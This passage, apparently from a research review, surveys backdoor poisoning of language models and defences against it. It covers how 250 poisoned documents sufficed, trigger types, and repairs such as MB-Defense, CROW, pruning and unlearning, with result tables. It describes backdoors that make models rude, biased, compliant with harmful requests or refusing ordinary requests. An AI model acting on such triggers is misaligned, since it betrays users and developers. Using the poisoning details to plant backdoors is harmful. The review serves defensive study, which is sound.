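L = −Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to xₜ, the token that actually came next. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on enormous amounts of text from the web.

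Training also has several phases. Pretraining on web text comes first and uses by far the most data. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer requests, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones. An attacker can poison any of these phases, and a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually cannot inspect the data used in earlier phases.

In language models, the harm is an unwanted behaviour instead of a wrong class. Researchers have planted backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, switch language, insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or disparage a politician. They often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. They replace clean accuracy with scores on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or MT-bench, which measures how helpful answers are. Triggers are also more varied, and can be a rare string such as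 "cf", a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic.

### Finding 250 documents in a corpus

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The researchers, some from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

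The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by at least 50. By the end of training, the increase was more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table gives the resulting poisoning rates for the standard amount of training data, about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column assumes clean documents have the same average length.

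| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 620,000 |

The rarer the poison, the further it must lie from the clean data for the spectral-signature guarantee to apply. In the CIFAR-10 example, one image in 100 was poisoned, but each class was searched separately, and the minimum distance for the patched bird class was 8.1 standard deviations. A corpus has no classes to search separately, so the minimum for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 1,900 standard deviations. Dividing the corpus by source or topic would help if the poison were concentrated. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into a group of one million, the minimum would drop to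 about 155, which is still very large.

A filter can miss some poisoned documents and still prevent a backdoor. A text filter with the error rates reported for the detector Telltale would leave about 11 of the 250 poisoned documents in the largest corpus, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. It would also delete up to 940,000 clean documents, but losing them would probably do little harm to a corpus of 155 million. False alarms may therefore matter less here than for a small image dataset. It is much less certain that a filter could reach these error rates on poison it was not designed for.

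Gibberish is probably one of the easier kinds of poison to filter, because random tokens are unpredictable. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, for which the poison can be ordinary German text, by continuing to train Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

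The backdoored models rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tries a similar phrase may still see nothing wrong.

A filter also has to recognise harmful data by inspecting it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean, contrasting data can strengthen some kinds of poison, so checking a dataset in isolation can underestimate the danger.

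Some filters screen prompts while the model is in use. ONION uses GPT-2, a small language model, to check each word in a prompt, and removes the word if the rest becomes much more predictable without it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested ONION on a version of Llama2-7B with a backdoor that makes it rude. ONION reduced attack success from 84% to 29% when the trigger was "cf", but only from 96% to 87% when it was a sentence structure and from 96% to 81% when it was an ordinary sentence about a film. The assumption that poison looks unusual therefore holds for odd words but is much weaker for natural language.

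### Wrong labels and excessive influence

Loss correction is hard to apply to generated text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a transition matrix would have 40 billion entries. More fundamentally, many different tokens can correctly follow the same text, so there is no single correct label. In Kim and Lee's experiments, the rude answers kept the factual content of the originals, so a check for factual errors would not detect them. Refusals are also hard to label as errors, because refusing is the right response to some requests. Correction can still be useful for text classifiers, such as the film-review models on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested it.

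Limiting the influence of each training example still makes sense in principle, but 250 documents are a lot to defend against this way. In a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, 250 added documents could change 250 votes. A guarantee would therefore need a winning margin of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. With 500 models, each would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. Votes would also be difficult to compare, because two good answers can use entirely different words.

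Differential privacy has the same difficulty. For 250 documents, it limits the change in probability to a factor of e^(250ε), where ε is the privacy budget. Keeping this factor below e, about 2.7, would require a budget below 0.004, far stricter than the budgets of 1 and 8 that *Amulet* tested. Weaker settings might still work in practice, as they sometimes did for images, but they would give no meaningful guarantee.

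Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor took more poisoned examples to form when many of those examples shared a batch. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates. If so, the backdoor builds up through many small updates, and a defence that looks only for a few unusually large ones could miss it.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

The training defence that Kim and Lee propose does not try to find the attacker's poison. The defender plants additional backdoors and then trains the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will also ignore the attacker's. Their method, MB-Defense, has three steps:

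1. The defender chooses four meaningless triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pairs each with a fixed string of random words.
2. Each trigger goes into 1% of the instruction-tuning examples, with its random string as the answer. The model trains on all the data, including any poison from the attacker.
3. The defender takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and adds the four triggers to them. Further training teaches the model to give the proper answers instead of the random words.

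The loss in step 3 is

CE(x, y) − λ · ln σ(P(y | x′) / P(y′ | x′))

where CE is the ordinary loss on a request x and its proper answer y. The request with a defender's trigger is x′, and y′ is the random string. The function σ increases with its input, so the second term rewards the model for finding the proper answer more probable than the random string. Kim and Lee set λ, the weight of this term, to 0.1.

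They tested the method on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples, after poisoning 20% of it. For the backdoor that makes the model rude, the table gives results averaged over four kinds of trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of 218 ordinary requests that the model answered properly, as judged by GPT-4o. Fine-mixing replaces half the weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result.

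| Defence | Llama2-7B: attack success | Llama2-7B: clean accuracy | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Qwen3-8B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 67% | 53% | 47% | 85% |
| ONION | 63% | 49% | 57% | 83% |
| Fine-mixing | 33% | 54% | 16% | 86% |
| MB-Defense | under 1% | 53% | under 1% | 78% |

MB-Defense also worked against a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests. Attack success was below 4% in all 16 tests on these two models.

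Kim and Lee report that the defence lowered accuracy by less than 7% compared with the poisoned model. The loss looks larger when the comparison is a Qwen3-8B model trained on clean Alpaca data, which answered 90% of requests properly, 12 points more than the defended model. Most of that gap existed before the defence was applied, presumably because of the poison. Without running the defence on a model that was never poisoned, it is impossible to know how much accuracy a developer with clean data would lose by using it.

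Some evidence suggests that the two sets of backdoors merge. Kim and Lee compared how the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers changed the model's internal representation of a request. Between 21% and 38% of the change caused by one kind of trigger lay along the two main directions of the change caused by the other, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions. The defender's triggers also sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour.

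On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, four defensive triggers kept attack success below 1%, but with six it ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to treat any odd pattern as a signal for special behaviour. Clean accuracy was also about ten points lower with six triggers than with four, so a defender could have noticed a problem without knowing the attacker's trigger. Kim and Lee did not test models with backdoors from several attackers.

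### Pruning attention heads

A finished model may already contain a backdoor when a developer obtains it. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a language model, a result cited in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026). Much of the work since has looked for repairs that target the backdoor itself.

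One approach is to prune attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. If a few heads carry the signal from the trigger, deleting them might remove the backdoor, much as fine-pruning deletes idle neurons. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored text classifiers handled triggered inputs better after heads that focused heavily on the trigger were removed. Bouger and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which removing about 3% of the heads was enough to suppress a backdoor.

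However, the attention heads that respond to a trigger may also have normal functions. Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted triggers that switch the output language. According to Bouger and colleagues, the heads that responded to these triggers largely overlapped with those that normally control the output language. Pruning those heads could therefore damage the model's ability to write in other languages.

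A defender also has to find the right heads without knowing the trigger. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of doing this on BERT, a small 2018 language model that they used to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. Each method removed the heads that seemed least important on clean text, and most stopped when accuracy fell below a limit. The table shows how often the model classified negative sentences with the trigger as positive.

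| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Writing-style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning method for that trigger | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 93% in all these cases. Pruning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it beat raising the learning rate only by a margin smaller than the variation between runs. The results do not include a model that was never poisoned, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the backdoor, because rewriting a sentence in the style of the Bible or a poem could confuse a small classifier even without one.

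The number of heads that focus on a trigger may also be a poor measure of a backdoor's strength. After MB-Defense, Llama2-7B's average attention to the trigger "cf" fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, even though the attack had almost stopped working. The model apparently still detected the trigger but no longer responded to it. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) keeps the suspicious heads and retrains them. It is based on the observation that some heads show unusually similar attention patterns when the text contains a trigger.

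### Smoothing the changes between layers

CROW, a repair method from Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, looks for a backdoor in the way a text's representation changes from one layer to the next. In a clean model these changes are usually gradual, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt ones. For each token t and layer l, the method measures the change as

1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

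where H is the representation and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The value is 0 if the direction stays the same. The consistency loss is the average over all tokens and layers. For each batch of clean text, the defender then

1. finds the small change to the input representation that raises the consistency loss most, as a substitute for the unknown trigger,
2. runs the model on the changed input and measures the consistency loss again,
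3. updates the weights to lower the ordinary loss plus α times this consistency loss.

The repair is meant to keep a small disturbance from growing as it passes through the model's layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large (1.1³² ≈ 21). The repair needs only 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

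CROW reduced the average attack success rate from 33% to 0.5% across five backdoors that changed the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's answers. Fine-tuning reduced the rate to 10%, and pruning small weights reduced it to 15%. CROW was less effective against a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, reducing attack success from 95% to 20%. A larger α brought this below 3%, but a defender who does not know the trigger could not have measured the improvement.

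CROW seemed to preserve the models' usefulness. In one test, the MT-bench score of a backdoored Llama-2-7B rose from 2.72 to 3.80 out of 10, though as with the undertrained image models, the gain may come from further training of a weak model. Mistral-7B's score fell from 5.18 to 4.54.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger drop in MMLU accuracy. They assumed that the attacker was the company that built the model and could poison as much of the fine-tuning data as it liked. Their backdoors slanted Llama-2-7B's answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The table shows averages for the negative slants, where another language model scored negativity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

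| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, before and after CROW | MMLU, before and after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several words together | 0.21 → 0.15 | 44% → 40% |
| EmbedX | Chosen words | 0.22 → 0.19 | 43% → 38% |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 → 0.39 | 46% → 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 → 0.12 | 43% → 32% |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 → 0.16 | 36% → 29% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model scored 18 points above that level after supervised fine-tuning, but only 7 points above it after CROW. CROW removed the slant from the other two topic-based attacks but did not reduce the slant from VPI at all, so the topic trigger cannot fully explain the failure. VPI used training answers from the stronger model GPT-4 and produced the strongest slant, which may have made it harder to remove.

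The MMLU losses may come from CROW's penalty on large changes to the representation between layers. Layers compute by changing the representation, so the penalty could suppress useful changes as well as those caused by the trigger. Testing CROW on an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned could confirm this, but Das and colleagues do not report such a test.

They also tested CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's next-token probabilities with those of a second, clean model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen uses the clean model's token instead. This brought negativity back to 0.13 or 0.14 on average and kept MMLU at about 46%. However, CleanGen has to keep two models in memory, and the clean model in this test was the original Llama-2 that the attacker had started from. A defender who has that model could often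 use it instead of the suspect one.

### Removing unknown triggers by unlearning known ones

Both MB-Defense and ProtoPurify, another recent repair, assume that different backdoors have something in common. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced ProtoPurify in *Plato's Form*. They trained pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and found that the weight differences within each pair pointed in similar directions for different attacks. Their method combines these differences into a few typical patterns, chooses the one most similar to the suspect model's changes, and weakens the matching parts of that model's later layers. They report attack success below 10% with less than a 3% loss of ordinary performance, and stable results on models without a backdoor.

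Bouger and colleagues tested whether unlearning one backdoor removes others in six models with one to eight billion parameters, each containing up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed all letters to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

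Removing one backdoor took 20 steps of training on ordinary text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples and the rest of the text left unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor, or either of the backdoors that changed the case of letters, also removed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors in place, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the removal.

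By contrast, removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors, and removing the one for "Bob" left the French backdoor almost intact. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in style or language.

They also compared the internal changes that each removal caused. For every attention head and every other main component of the model, they measured how far its output moved on text with a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals:

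distance = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|

where dᵢ and dⱼ are a component's average movements under removals i and j. When the distance between another removal and the backdoor's own removal was small, the backdoor usually disappeared. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models, and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. A defender cannot calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because it requires both the trigger and a successful removal for comparison.

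Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, so that unknown ones disappear too. The Gaperon results provide some support. The researchers added a lower-case backdoor to those models after pretraining, and removing it also weakened the French and German backdoors that dated from pretraining.

The main weakness of the experiment is that all the triggers have the same form. The model may have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words, which would not help against a trigger that is a topic or a writing style. MB-Defense has stronger evidence here, because its two-letter triggers also protected against triggers based on sentence structure or writing style. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) adds that a model can still depend on a trigger, or come to depend on a different one, even after the original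 attack has weakened. Its method trains the model to give similar outputs with and without an inserted trigger.

### How far the results extend to larger models

The head-pruning comparison used a small classifier, so it is weak evidence about modern chatbots. The tests of CROW, MB-Defense and trigger unlearning used models that generate text, but the largest had 13 billion parameters and none was a current frontier model. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo experiment came closest to a large commercial system, but it tested an attack rather than a defence.

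Their largest pretraining corpus was also small by recent standards. According to Kim and Lee, Qwen3-8B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, the poisoning rate would be about 0.000001%, or roughly one document in 86 million. Nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant up to that scale, or for more complex behaviours than those tested.

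Kim and Lee found some signs that more pretraining makes backdoor triggers less effective. The "cf" trigger worked 84% of the time on Llama2-7B, which trained on two trillion tokens, but only 49% of the time on Qwen3-8B, which trained on more. The difference was smaller for a sentence-structure trigger, at 96% compared with 88%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

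Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic instruction and safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they had not planted those backdoors during pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data.
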